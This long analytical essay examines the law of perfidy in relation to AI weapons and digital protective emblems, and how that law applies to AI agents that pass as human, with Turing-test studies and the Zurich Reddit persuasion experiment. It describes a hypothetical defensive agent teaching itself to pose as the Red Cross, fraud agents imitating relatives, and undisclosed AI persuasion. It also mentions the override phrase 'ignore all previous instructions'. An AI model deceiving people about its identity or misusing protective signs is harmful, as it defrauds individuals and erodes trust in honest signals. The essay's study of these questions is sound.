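She had already noted a debate about whether the law should treat a machine's decisions as a kind of belief. In a 2026 article, she, White and Kwik argue that it should. They propose a functional reading of reliance, in which a system relies on a signal if the signal causes it to do what the duty to protect requires. A system that classifies a convoy as protected and therefore holds back an otherwise lawful attack has relied on the convoy's signals, whatever happens inside the system.

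Their main reason is that the ban exists to keep protective signs usable, not to spare anyone from feeling betrayed. A false medical convoy makes real ones less credible whether it fools a gunner or the gunner's software. They also regard the software as an extension of the human decisions it replaces. That seems right, since commanders who let software decide when to hold fire are themselves trusting the signs it reads.

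The functional reading is more persuasive as an account of what states must not do than as a basis for convicting someone. The International Criminal Court's statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. A defendant could argue that treating a software classification as "confidence" is such an extension.

#### Signs that only machines can see

A deception might also exploit patterns that an AI system has learned to associate with medical vehicles, without using any sign that a person would recognise. White, Kwik and Velenczei would still call this perfidy if someone designed it to make the system misidentify something as a protected object, then used the resulting protection from attack to kill.

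Perfidy can be hard to distinguish from lawful camouflage. Suppose an army disguises a tank so that enemy software will not recognise it as a tank, and the software happens to classify it as an ambulance. The army has gained protection it did not seek. If it had planned that result and used the protection to attack, the case would look like perfidy. The tank would look the same in both cases, so a court would need evidence of what the disguise's designers intended.

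### The compliance paradox

Protective signs create what White, Kwik and Velenczei call a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army's systems respect these signs, the more easily an enemy can exploit them. If the law allowed such exploitation, armies would have a strong reason to build systems that gave the signs less weight or ignored them, and real medical convoys would suffer.

Boothby has suggested that machines may be harder to fool in some ways because they feel no pity for the wounded. The three authors reply that consistency makes machines vulnerable. An enemy can study a system that always applies the same rule and work out how to trigger it. A deception that works against one copy may also work against all the others.

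In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg proposed marking hospitals with signals that autonomous weapons could detect, using radar and other sensors. They recognised that a signal that automatically stops an attack would be more tempting to misuse than a painted cross. Misuse would also be harder to expose. People can photograph a red cross on an ammunition store, but a drone might turn away from a false signal without its operators ever finding out. An attacking army could also cheat by switching off the detection and blaming a software fault.

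The paradox is a prediction about incentives, and White, Kwik and Velenczei give no example of an army that has made its systems ignore protective signs. Human soldiers who respect the red cross have always faced the same risk, and most of the law on perfidy exists to contain it. A ban would probably not be enough on its own, because people so rarely face trial. White and colleagues accept that armies will also need systems that are harder to exploit. Hinck and colleagues suggest asking a human to decide unclear cases, but that is possible only if the weapon is still in contact with someone.

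### Misuse that nobody ordered

An AI system might also start using a protective sign without anyone telling it to. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, describe how in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). (IHL stands for international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict.)

One example is an AI agent that defends a military computer network. Its developers might train it through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions best achieve a goal, such as reducing the number of successful attacks. The agent might find in past data that attackers tend to spare systems belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If it can use decoys, it might then make the military network look like an ICRC system.

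Kwik and Wiese argue that a defensive agent could pose as the ICRC, but they describe no real case of this. Their reasoning is plausible because the agent would need only a goal, some data and the ability to disguise a network. It does not show how likely the behaviour is.

#### Why the agent's operators could still break the law

The agent's disguise would not be perfidy, because no person intended to betray the enemy's trust and a purely defensive deception would not normally kill, injure or capture anyone. It would probably still violate Article 38 of the Protocol, which bans any improper use of the red cross, even one that deceives nobody. On Kwik and Wiese's initial reading, it therefore doesn't matter that the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse, nor does it matter whether the disguise fooled a person or another AI system.

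It makes sense that the rule on perfidy requires intent and the rule on the red cross does not. Armies may deceive each other in many ways, so the law needs intent to separate perfidy from ordinary tricks. But a combat unit has no lawful reason to display a red cross, and every false one makes real ones less trusted, whatever the person or machine behind it intended. In the past, the lack of an intent requirement for the red cross hardly mattered, because someone had to deliberately paint it.

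Even when a state has broken the treaty, there may be nobody to prosecute. At the International Criminal Court, misusing the emblem is a crime only if it results in death or serious injury, and prosecutors must generally prove intent and knowledge.

The answer also changes with the disguise the agent chooses:

- **A civilian network.** This seems to be allowed in pure defence, because the ban on feigning civilian status mainly concerns killing, injuring or capturing someone. Kwik and Wiese compare it to camouflage.
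- **An enemy network.** Lawyers disagree. Some think the law forbids using enemy signs only in support of an attack, while others think it also forbids using them to protect military operations.
- **A humanitarian network without the emblem.** A fake website that displays a red cross is a fairly clear violation. It is less clear whether an internet address or a pattern of traffic counts as a protected sign, because the treaties had physical objects in mind.

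Kwik and Wiese suggest training defensive agents not to imitate particular organisations, signs and addresses. They acknowledge this is technically difficult, partly because these agents can face many situations and take many actions. They also want protected organisations to adopt digital signs that an agent would be very unlikely to fake.

### A red cross for computers

The ICRC has been working on such a sign since 2020. The leading design is the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, which marks servers, networks and other digital equipment as protected. *An Authenticated Digital EMblem* (Linker, Jackson and Basin, 2023), an early technical draft, used a slightly different name.

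Humanitarian organizations need protection from cyberattacks. In 2022, an attack hit ICRC servers that held personal data on more than 515,000 people. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), another attack in May 2026 exposed data that the World Food Programme held on 600,000 households in Gaza. An emblem would mainly help attackers who want to obey the law, for instance by letting them keep malicious software away from a hospital. It would not physically stop attacks like these, and criminals seeking a ransom might ignore it.

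#### How it differs from a painted cross

A painted red cross is easy to copy, but forging an ADEM emblem would require the secret key used to create its cryptographic signature. Others can check the signature with a matching public key. Proposed credentials for civilian AI agents rely on similar methods.

The attacker must also be able to check the emblem without the hospital noticing. Samit D'Cunha and Mauro Vignati, who work on the project at the ICRC, point out that people can look at a painted cross without revealing themselves. In *The Digital Emblem* (2026), ADEM's lead designer, Felix Linker, explains that the most important users are the people who want to attack. They would have little reason to check an emblem if doing so exposed their operation.

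A valid signature still depends on someone deciding who may use it. D'Cunha and Vignati want the authority responsible for each user to decide when and where to display an emblem, as with the painted cross, without a central body to issue or approve emblems. Hinck and colleagues prefer a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC, which could cancel the certificate behind an emblem after misuse. They would also let it cancel every emblem used by an offending side. That might deter cheating, but it would leave real hospitals unmarked because of what their army had done. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) listed who would certify users among the questions still open when the project entered its current phase in July 2026.

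A properly issued emblem cannot prove that everything behind it deserves protection. Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, criticise ADEM for relying on the honesty of whoever runs the marked system. A dishonest administrator could extend the mark to military machines, as an army might carry ammunition in a real ambulance. Their alternative uses protected hardware inside each device to produce the proof. In their prototype, this added about 144 milliseconds to each new connection. They accept that someone who extracted the hardware's secret keys could still copy the emblem.

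With the false convoy, too, a reliable digital emblem could stop an army from inventing a medical identity, but not from misusing one it already holds for its own medical service.

Marking a hospital's systems could also help attackers find them. The ICRC (2022) thought this added fairly little risk from skilled attackers, who can often identify hospitals already. It thought the emblem might also expose hospitals to less skilled attackers, but that they would be less able to do harm. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear about marking military ambulances in 1864, and that the marking made them safer. That is encouraging, but a soldier could see an ambulance's crew and patients, while someone attacking a hospital's systems may not see the people inside.

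#### What the trials have shown

The trials have so far produced little public evidence about whether the emblem works. Several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype. It also featured in Crossed Swords 2025, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in which about 240 participants from 40 countries practised both attack and defence. *Exercise Crossed Swords*, by the exercise's directors Dall and Hladky (2025), lists the emblem among the new technologies included but does not report whether any attacker saw it and held back. Linker confirms that the prototype was first tested with NATO that year but gives no results either.

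An exercise could show that attackers can find and check the emblem, but it would be weaker evidence that they would respect it in a war, when sparing a target might put them at a disadvantage.

The ICRC expects testing and refining the digital emblem to take several more years. Two international bodies also have to agree on technical standards, and states would have to add the emblem to the laws of war. The law already protects hospitals' computer systems, but Gisel says that adding the emblem would extend the existing rules on emblems to it, including states' duty to suppress misuse. States could amend the annex to the 1977 Protocol that already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer.

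## How far do the war rules fit AI agents in peacetime?

The law of armed conflict does not apply in peacetime, so a misleading email is not perfidy, but the law's reasoning is still useful here. Soldiers may hide under a camouflage net but not behind a white flag, and some of the reasons for that distinction have little to do with war.

### Matching the terms

A duty on AI agents to disclose what they are resembles the fighter's duty to be recognisable. Websites and platforms that block bots must work out which visitors are bots, much as attackers must check their targets, and they shut out a person each time they mistake one for a bot. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires armies to treat someone as a civilian if they doubt that person's status. A website that followed the same presumption would admit visitors it was unsure about, including some bots.

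Critics of broad labelling laws worry about this kind of mistake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay on American free-speech law, warns that careless rules could lead platforms to take down lawful posts by humans. Lamo and Calo (2019) add that enforcement could unmask anonymous speakers. A person whom a platform wrongly suspects of being a bot may have to show identification to prove otherwise.

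The rule against perfidy is harder to apply to AI agents in peacetime, and the first difficulty is protected status. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war* in the International Cyber Law Toolkit, an online legal guide, perfidy involves only protections under the laws of war, not those based on morality or other law. Most of what people give someone they believe is human rests on morality or other law. This includes trust, as when Laura Mack relied on an emailed promise about her rent, patience, which the Subaru sales staff showed CarEdge's agent, and access, such as a seat at an online poker table that bots may not join. The comparison works only if ordinary decency between people deserves some of the protection that the treaties give to civilians.

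Like civilians in war, humans online wear no badge. Price (2020), in an article on perfidy, points out that civilians need no emblem to be safe from attack, so the ban on perfidy has to cover a status that people assume rather than see. He also explains that the drafters needed a precise test because a deception that is not perfidious, and breaks no other rule, is a lawful ruse. A vague ban on "treachery" would have let each side draw that line by its own sense of fairness, and nobody could have enforced it. A peacetime ban on abusing the trust people give to humans would have the same weakness unless it specified which trust it covered.

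Perfidy also needs an act that invites confidence. Saying "I'm a real person" clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether silence does. A fighter in civilian clothes can mislead without speaking, because the enemy expects fighters to look different. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* builds on an account by the robot ethicists Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which a speaker deceives by breaking the normal expectations of a conversation to serve a hidden purpose. Even a true statement can do this if it distracts the listener from what matters. On this account, an AI agent's silence deceives only while people expect a human. An unlabelled email from a leasing office's AI agent could mislead a tenant today, but it would not in ten years if everyone by then assumed that software writes such emails.

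Betrayal requires someone to turn that confidence against the person who gave it. As with machines in war, the intention has to come from the people behind the agent. Danaher reserves the word "betrayal" for robots whose signals hide something they can do. One of his examples is a robot that politely turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He thinks that displaying feelings a robot lacks is usually not a worrying form of deception. An AI agent that passes for human can do both. Suppose a friendly leasing agent asks a tenant how work is going, and its operator saves the answer for the next rent review. The operator betrays the tenant by saving the answer, rather than by having the agent feign friendliness.

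The harm requirement needs the most adjustment. The Toolkit's definition of perfidy leaves out damage to property and effects that occur only in cyberspace, which cover nearly everything an AI agent can do to someone online. A peacetime rule would have to count the loss of money, homes and private information as harm, and decide whether to count wasted time. Lowering the threshold for harm would bring the rule closer to a general ban on passing as human. States faced a similar choice over Article 37. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, the International Committee of the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban.

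The stricter rules on the red cross, which apply even without harm or intent, would suit an AI agent that answers "yes" when asked whether it is human. An agent has no obvious honest reason to say so, except in fiction the user has chosen and perhaps in police work. Lawmakers could ban that answer outright and treat silence more like wearing civilian clothes, which is often innocent.

### Four test cases

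#### A service bot with a human name

A phone company's AI agent introduces itself as Emma and helps a customer restart a router. The customer may well think Emma is a person. Gausen and colleagues would treat the name as part of a role, which is acceptable as long as the agent answers honestly when asked whether it is an AI. The company does not use the customer's trust to harm him, and he loses nothing, so this is not much like perfidy. It isn't a ruse either, because soldiers expect tricks from the enemy, while the customer has no reason to see the phone company as an opponent.

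The case comes closer to perfidy if the company uses Emma's friendliness to talk customers out of refunds they are owed. Mack's case lies in between. Olivia's apology and easy manner gave Mack no reason to doubt the extension, but the eviction notice came because the office did not honour it. A human employee who granted an extension by mistake could have caused the same harm. Most experts on perfidy want a close link between the deception and the harm, and here the link is loose.

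#### A buying agent that keeps silent

CarEdge's agent emails a dealer about a car without saying that it is software. This is the closest of the four cases to a ruse. Buyer and dealer want different prices, each hides the figure they would settle for, and each knows the other is doing so. Hiding that software writes the emails gives the buyer one more advantage of the same kind. The dealer's staff may waste an afternoon, but that can also happen with a human buyer.

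The laws of war hold negotiation to a higher standard than combat. One of the customary rules on Henckaerts's list allows commanders to make non-hostile contact with the enemy if they do so in good faith. That seems to concern whether the talks are genuine, not who drafts the letters. A CarEdge customer who wants the car would meet this standard, but the Subaru manager who used the agent on his own sales staff would not, since he presumably didn't intend to buy a Subaru.

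#### A fraud agent that poses as a relative

An AI agent phones a retired man in his grandson's voice, claims to be under arrest and asks for bail money. This closely matches perfidy, except that it involves no physical harm. The caller appeals to the man's sense of obligation to his family, and the operator intends from the start to steal the money.

However, the caller abuses the status of a grandson more than the status of a human being, and a human mimic would commit the same wrong. The resemblance to perfidy therefore supports heavy penalties for impersonation, but does little to settle whether honest AI agents should label themselves. AI does change the number of calls. White, Kwik and Velenczei observe in their Lieber Institute article that human perfidy is limited by how many people will take part, while AI systems can repeat a successful deception across a whole fleet. A fraud operation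 can likewise repeat its deception more often when it no longer has to hire callers.

#### An undercover police agent

When a police AI agent poses as a thirteen-year-old in a chat room to catch adults who make sexual approaches, the police and the suspect are adversaries, and the suspect has no obvious right to know who is in the room. The closest wartime parallels are spies and soldiers in enemy uniform, who do not commit perfidy merely by wearing a disguise. The important lie is about age, and a human officer would tell it too. Some disclosure laws exempt police work.

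An arrest resembles capture, which Article 37 covers, so the outcome alone would not rule out the comparison with perfidy. The comparison depends more on the status the police choose to imitate. If the agent posed as a volunteer on a suicide helpline to collect confessions, it would damage a service that innocent people need, much as a gunman in an ambulance does. Isaac and Bridewell accept robotic deception that serves a greater good, and studies that Danaher cites suggest people give results more weight when judging robots than when judging each other. Catching a predator might justify deception in the chat room, but it is a weaker defence of deception on the helpline, because people in trouble might stop calling.

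### Where the comparison fails

The law of armed conflict tolerates a great deal of deception because enemies expect it from each other. Most AI agents, however, are not enemies of the people they write to. A tenant, for example, has a contract with the landlord and can reasonably expect more honesty than an army owes its opponent. Applying all the war rules to AI agents, including the permission to use ruses, would therefore give operators too much freedom to deceive.

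Armies also have a mutual interest in the rules. Both sides have wounded soldiers, so both lose if nobody trusts the red cross any more. Under another of Henckaerts's customary rules, the duties do not legally depend on reciprocity, but armies' willingness to respect them probably does to some extent. A leasing company has much less to fear, because its tenants cannot respond with disguised agents of their own. Companies share an interest in people trusting their messages, but a company that passes its agent off as human keeps the whole benefit and bears only a small part of the resulting distrust.

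Neither an AI agent that marks itself nor its operator gains anything like a uniformed soldier's immunity. The agent is more like a rebel in a civil war, who also lacks that immunity. Corn notes that experts often look to the ban on perfidy to discourage disguise in such wars. A disclosure duty for AI agents would similarly have to rely on penalties, unless lawmakers or platforms offered marked agents something in return.

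The harm from AI agents passing as human is also seldom physical, which weakens the case for criminal penalties. But the case against marking is weaker too, because a label may lose an operator a sale, while a uniform can get a soldier killed. Adding a line of text to an email is a small burden compared with what the laws of war require of fighters to protect strangers, though strangers also gain much less from it.

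### What carries over

Perfidy is banned partly because each abuse makes honest signals less credible, and that reason does not depend on war. In *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), Sean Watts describes the ban as "a pledge of minimum respect and trust" between enemies and doubts that the laws of war could work without it.

AI agents that pretend to be human can harm honest people in the same way. A grandfather who has lost money to an AI posing as his grandson may hang up on the real one. Car dealers who suspect that most enquiries come from software may stop giving full answers, even to buyers who write their own emails. Gausen and colleagues expect that people who constantly risk talking to an undetected AI may become suspicious by default, and that staying suspicious would be a strain. The people harmed in these ways took no part in the deception, and most could not sue over it.

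This is still a prediction, and human fraudsters taught people to distrust phone calls and emails long before AI agents existed. If most unsolicited messages come from software, some of the suspicion is justified, but it still harms people whose genuine messages go unread.

The damage depends on discovery as well. A perfidious attack usually reveals itself, because the victim's comrades can see who fired. Passing often leaves no trace. If Emma fixes the router and the customer never learns what Emma was, he has no reason to distrust the next caller. The distrust comes later, when he reads that his phone company gives human names to software. (Agents that mix with human users so that websites cannot block one without blocking the other pose a different problem, closer to human shielding.)

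### Three positions

#### A general duty

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people", by analogy with counterfeit money. Societies punish counterfeiters severely because false money undermines trust. Dennett argued that the law should forbid both making counterfeit people and "passing along" ones that others had made.

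Dennett also argued that because people tend to treat anything that behaves like a person as if it had a mind, whoever controls counterfeit people can hold the public's attention and play on its fears. Some people would adopt opinions that leave them open to further manipulation, while others would stop paying attention and become passive. Dennett thought democracy depended on the informed consent of the governed, so either result would threaten it. He added that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

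Dennett proposed a watermark like the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes against copying. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the watermark and warns the user. He wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling it, and wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

Some readers thought Dennett was contradicting himself by calling a convincing AI system a fake, because he had long argued that we can properly credit a system with beliefs and desires if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Danaher rejects this objection on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. A system could have beliefs without being a person, and a company that commanded an army of real people could manipulate the public too.

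Danaher has different doubts. He notes that rulers often punished counterfeiters to protect their control of the currency, and debased it themselves when they needed money. He suspects that some hostility to counterfeit people likewise comes from educated workers who fear losing an advantage. Even if he is right, that would not make Dennett wrong. A stronger objection is that many kinds of AI can threaten people's freedom, whether or not they resemble a person. A video feed, for example, can hold someone's attention for hours without imitating a human.

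This objection applies to only part of Dennett's case. A label would not stop a chatbot from flattering or frightening people, so a disclosure duty is at best a partial answer to manipulation. It more directly addresses the loss of trust, which is the part of his argument that the ban on perfidy supports.

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale defends a similar principle in calmer terms. He proposes that AI systems "should not counterfeit humanity" and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. Together, these rules would address disclosure and traceability.

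Whether or not Dennett's forecast is right, a general duty would also spare a tenant in Mack's position from having to prove that anyone meant to mislead her, because the missing label would be enough. It would protect even people who never discover that they were dealing with software and so never complain.

#### A ban on harmful deception

Supporters of a narrower rule argue that a general duty would cover bots it was not meant to cover. Lamo and Calo see bots as a new medium that can inform, entertain and criticise. They argue that disclosure laws are poorly suited to their stated goals and could help private companies and other governments censor speech. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends California's bot-labelling law as a possible model because it targets specific problems, and accepts that some bots will go unlabelled as a result.

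The ban on perfidy is narrow in much the same way, and Watts finds that states have defined perfidy more and more narrowly over time. A principle that once guided soldiers in fighting honourably has become a formula better suited to lawyers and tribunals. A ban on harmful deception by AI agents might also become narrower, because proving what an operator intended is difficult and expensive. It would also not cover deceptions that are each too minor to count as harm but that together gradually erode trust.

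#### No special rule

Fraud law already covers people who lie for gain, and it generally applies whether they lie in person, by letter or through software. Those who think it is enough can argue that a criminal who ignores fraud law will ignore a labelling rule too. The rule might even help him, because if every honest operator labels its agents, people may assume an unlabelled voice is human.

Relying on fraud law leaves gaps because it usually requires a false statement about something important and a loss that follows from it. It often doesn't cover silence. A dealer who sold a car at an acceptable price to a buyer's AI agent would struggle to show any loss, and nobody can sue for fraud on the grounds that strangers have become more suspicious.

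The positions agree about the false grandson and differ mainly over everyday business:

| Case | General duty | Ban on harmful deception | Fraud law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service bot called Emma | Must disclose that it is an AI | Lawful unless the company exploits the mistake to harm the customer | Lawful unless a lie costs the customer something |
| Silent buying agent | Must disclose that it is an AI | Probably lawful | Usually lawful |
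| False grandson | Unlawful even before any money changes hands | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Undercover police agent | Needs an exception | Depends on whether arrest counts as harm | Outside fraud law, though limits on police powers still apply |

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Opponents of a general duty can also argue that the content of a message matters more than its source. If Emma's instructions fix the router, they would be no better coming from a human. A lie about a car's mileage is just as false from a chatbot as from a salesman. Labels might also do harm if they lead people to dismiss good advice. On this view, the law should deal with false statements in the same way whether a human or an AI makes them.

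That argument is persuasive for claims the listener can check. It is less persuasive when a statement's value depends on who makes it. "I've used this car seat for two years with my own children" is false from any AI agent, however good the seat is. A council learns less about local opinion from a hundred letters against a new road if one operator's software wrote them all. The law of armed conflict similarly distinguishes lies about an army's plans from lies about protected status.

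Apologies are more disputed. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling", so a robot that expresses concern tricks people into imagining a mutual relationship. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reply that such signals help people and robots coordinate, and that no one has to believe anything false for this to work. Their reply is more convincing for a robot on the table than for an email from Olivia, because someone who can see the robot may respond to its sad face while knowing what it is, whereas Mack didn't know what Olivia was when she read that the office was sorry about her ceiling.

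Many messages would pass the objectors' test. A delivery time means the same whether a person or software sends it, so requiring a label on every such message would be hard to justify on these grounds. But a single conversation can contain some messages that pass the test and others that fail it. Olivia asked Mack for a payment date, which is a routine question for software. When Olivia then agreed to the date, Mack took the agreement as a promise that she could stay in her home.

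## Can people tell an AI agent from a person, and what changes when they are told?

A disclosure duty matters less if people can already tell an AI agent from a person. Much of the evidence comes from Turing tests, in which a judge questions hidden partners and tries to work out which is a machine. These tests are easier than everyday life in one respect, because the judge usually knows that a machine may be present and is looking for it, whereas Laura Mack was not looking for one when she emailed her leasing office.

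### Text chats with strangers

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen. Both tried to convince the judge that they were the human. The researchers ran 1,023 of these games with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. The games lasted up to five minutes, and half contained eight messages or fewer.

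In some games, the AI system had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In others, it was told only to convince the judge that it was human. The researchers also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that the judges were paying attention. Later they ran another 396 games in which the judges had to keep chatting for 15 minutes.

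The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human. A result of 50% is what guessing would produce.

| AI system | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
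| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people. This was possible because they compared each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines write. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

The students did somewhat better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69% of the time. Neither greater knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference.

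The persona mattered a great deal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could behave like people but were less able to work out how to do so on their own. A newer model seems to have worked it out. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions for passing. They expected Finnish judges to catch it, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. A test with 36 judges is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but the results show no sign of a strong one.

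Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as evidence of a human author, but when they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. They did slightly better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes. Jones and Bergen's most successful judges typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few tenants would try either tactic with a leasing office.

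Judges in the five-minute games directly asked whether a partner was human only 19% of the time, although they knew that one of their two partners was a machine. They may have expected a machine to lie. Still, if people who are trying to spot an AI seldom ask, requiring AI agents to answer honestly will not help many people who suspect nothing.

### Does a better test restore the difference?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that judges do much better under the right conditions. They compared a two-minute conversation in a single chat window with a five-minute test in which judges talked to a person and an AI side by side. The longer test also had a quiz on the instructions and a cash bonus for a correct answer. Correct answers rose from 44% in the shorter test to 71% in the longer one when the AI was told to act human, and from 68% to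 93% when it was not.

This result conflicts with Jones and Bergen's less than it seems to. The "longer" test lasted five minutes, the same as Jones and Bergen's shorter one. Several conditions changed at once, and each group had only 29 to 41 judges. In the single-window version the partner was always an AI, so judges who assumed everyone was human were always wrong, while the two-window version made them pick one partner as the AI. Rahimov and colleagues also tested only Llama 3.2 1B, which is about one four-hundredth the size of the LLaMa model that passed in San Diego, and they accept that more advanced systems might do better.

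Their complaints about an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's study are harder to dismiss. Its judges earned no bonus for being right, switched between judging and being judged, and failed to spot ELIZA about a quarter of the time. More motivated judges might also be better at spotting strong models. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether incentives, practice or expertise make judges more accurate.

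Extra time alone does not seem to help much. The 15-minute games had nearly three times as many messages as the five-minute ones, and judges still could not reliably pick out the human. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real group discussions from simulated ones, also found no significant effect of conversation length. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment without a time limit in which judges caught GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but that was an older model.

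### Imitating a friend

Posing as someone's grandson is harder for an AI agent than posing as a stranger. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in text by building a system to imitate a member of their team. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality test results, a 2,400-word autobiography and roughly 434,000 messages from a decade of his conversations.

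The judges were friends and colleagues who had known him for an average of about six and a half years. Each chatted for up to ten minutes with two partners about an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, and then decided which partner was their friend. Nobody told them that an AI was involved.

In ten games, the author was absent and the AI competed against another friend pretending to be him. Judges chose the AI in seven. In another 20 games, the AI competed against the author, and judges correctly chose him in 13. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, so these results cannot show that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell the AI from him. Even without an AI, people were not very good at this game. In 30 games among other groups of friends, judges picked the right person 17 times.

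When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. Some noticed that the system overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and saying "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. Another noticed that it did not push back when insulted, although the author would have.

It probably helped the AI that the author had to keep up two chats at once and that the rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to the topic. Outside the experiment, a grandfather who doubts he is talking to his grandson can ask what he gave him for his birthday. An agent with access to old messages might know the answer, although the one in the experiment made little use of what it had. When the author mentioned a trip to New Orleans that he and a judge had taken together, the AI, which was in the same chat, did not follow up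 on it.

### Voices and video

AI systems have been easier to recognise in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine speech systems available in 2025 and collected 2,968 judgements from 397 people who listened to these and other recordings. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their regular rhythm, flat emotion and lack of "um"s made them recognisable. Unlike Jones and Bergen, Li and colleagues found that people familiar with AI did better. The most experienced group was right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%.

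Newer synthetic voices still sound less human than real ones. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played listeners the same line spoken by an actor and by one of six commercial systems, over a simulated phone line. Listeners picked the synthetic voice as the more human 19% of the time. But a separate group, asked which speaker they would rather talk to, chose the synthetic voice 36% of the time, and the best-liked system matched the actors. Listeners did not know which voices were synthetic, so this does not show that customers would knowingly choose a machine.

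In Lavan, Irvine and colleagues' *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), copies of real people's voices could sound as real as the originals in single sentences from which the researchers had removed breaths and other noises. Listeners in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person in about 80% of cases, but recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60%. Both studies used recordings, so listeners could not ask questions, and both compared voices under good conditions. A frightened relative on the phone may hear only a few seconds of speech, and short clips are much harder to judge. Confidence is no guide, since the 47 listeners in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech and were consistently overconfident.

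People may also be growing more suspicious of real voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Listeners recognised real speech 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a comparable 2021 study, while their accuracy on fakes held steady. This is some of the first direct support for the worry that imitation makes honest signals less credible. However, people expect fakes in a listening test, and the result does not show that they now hang up on real callers.

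AI agents were easiest to detect on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI agents instructed to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% said they never had. They mentioned odd movements and voices most often. The agents also took almost four seconds on average to reply, while people usually take about a quarter of a second. The detection rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers asked people how long they had taken to realise they were talking to an AI, which gave the answer away. Faster replies and more realistic faces would remove some of the clues.

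For now, people usually cannot rely on their own judgement to recognise a capable AI agent by text, but they often can on a video call. A duty to disclose is therefore most useful in emails, texts and chat windows, and perhaps in short phone calls.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were taking part. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

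Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could be tailored to them. A third group imitated comments that had done well on the forum. According to the researchers' draft, the tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the untailored ones 17% and the imitations 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Profiling therefore added almost nothing to the success rate. The draft also reported that no forum user had suggested that an AI might be writing the comments.

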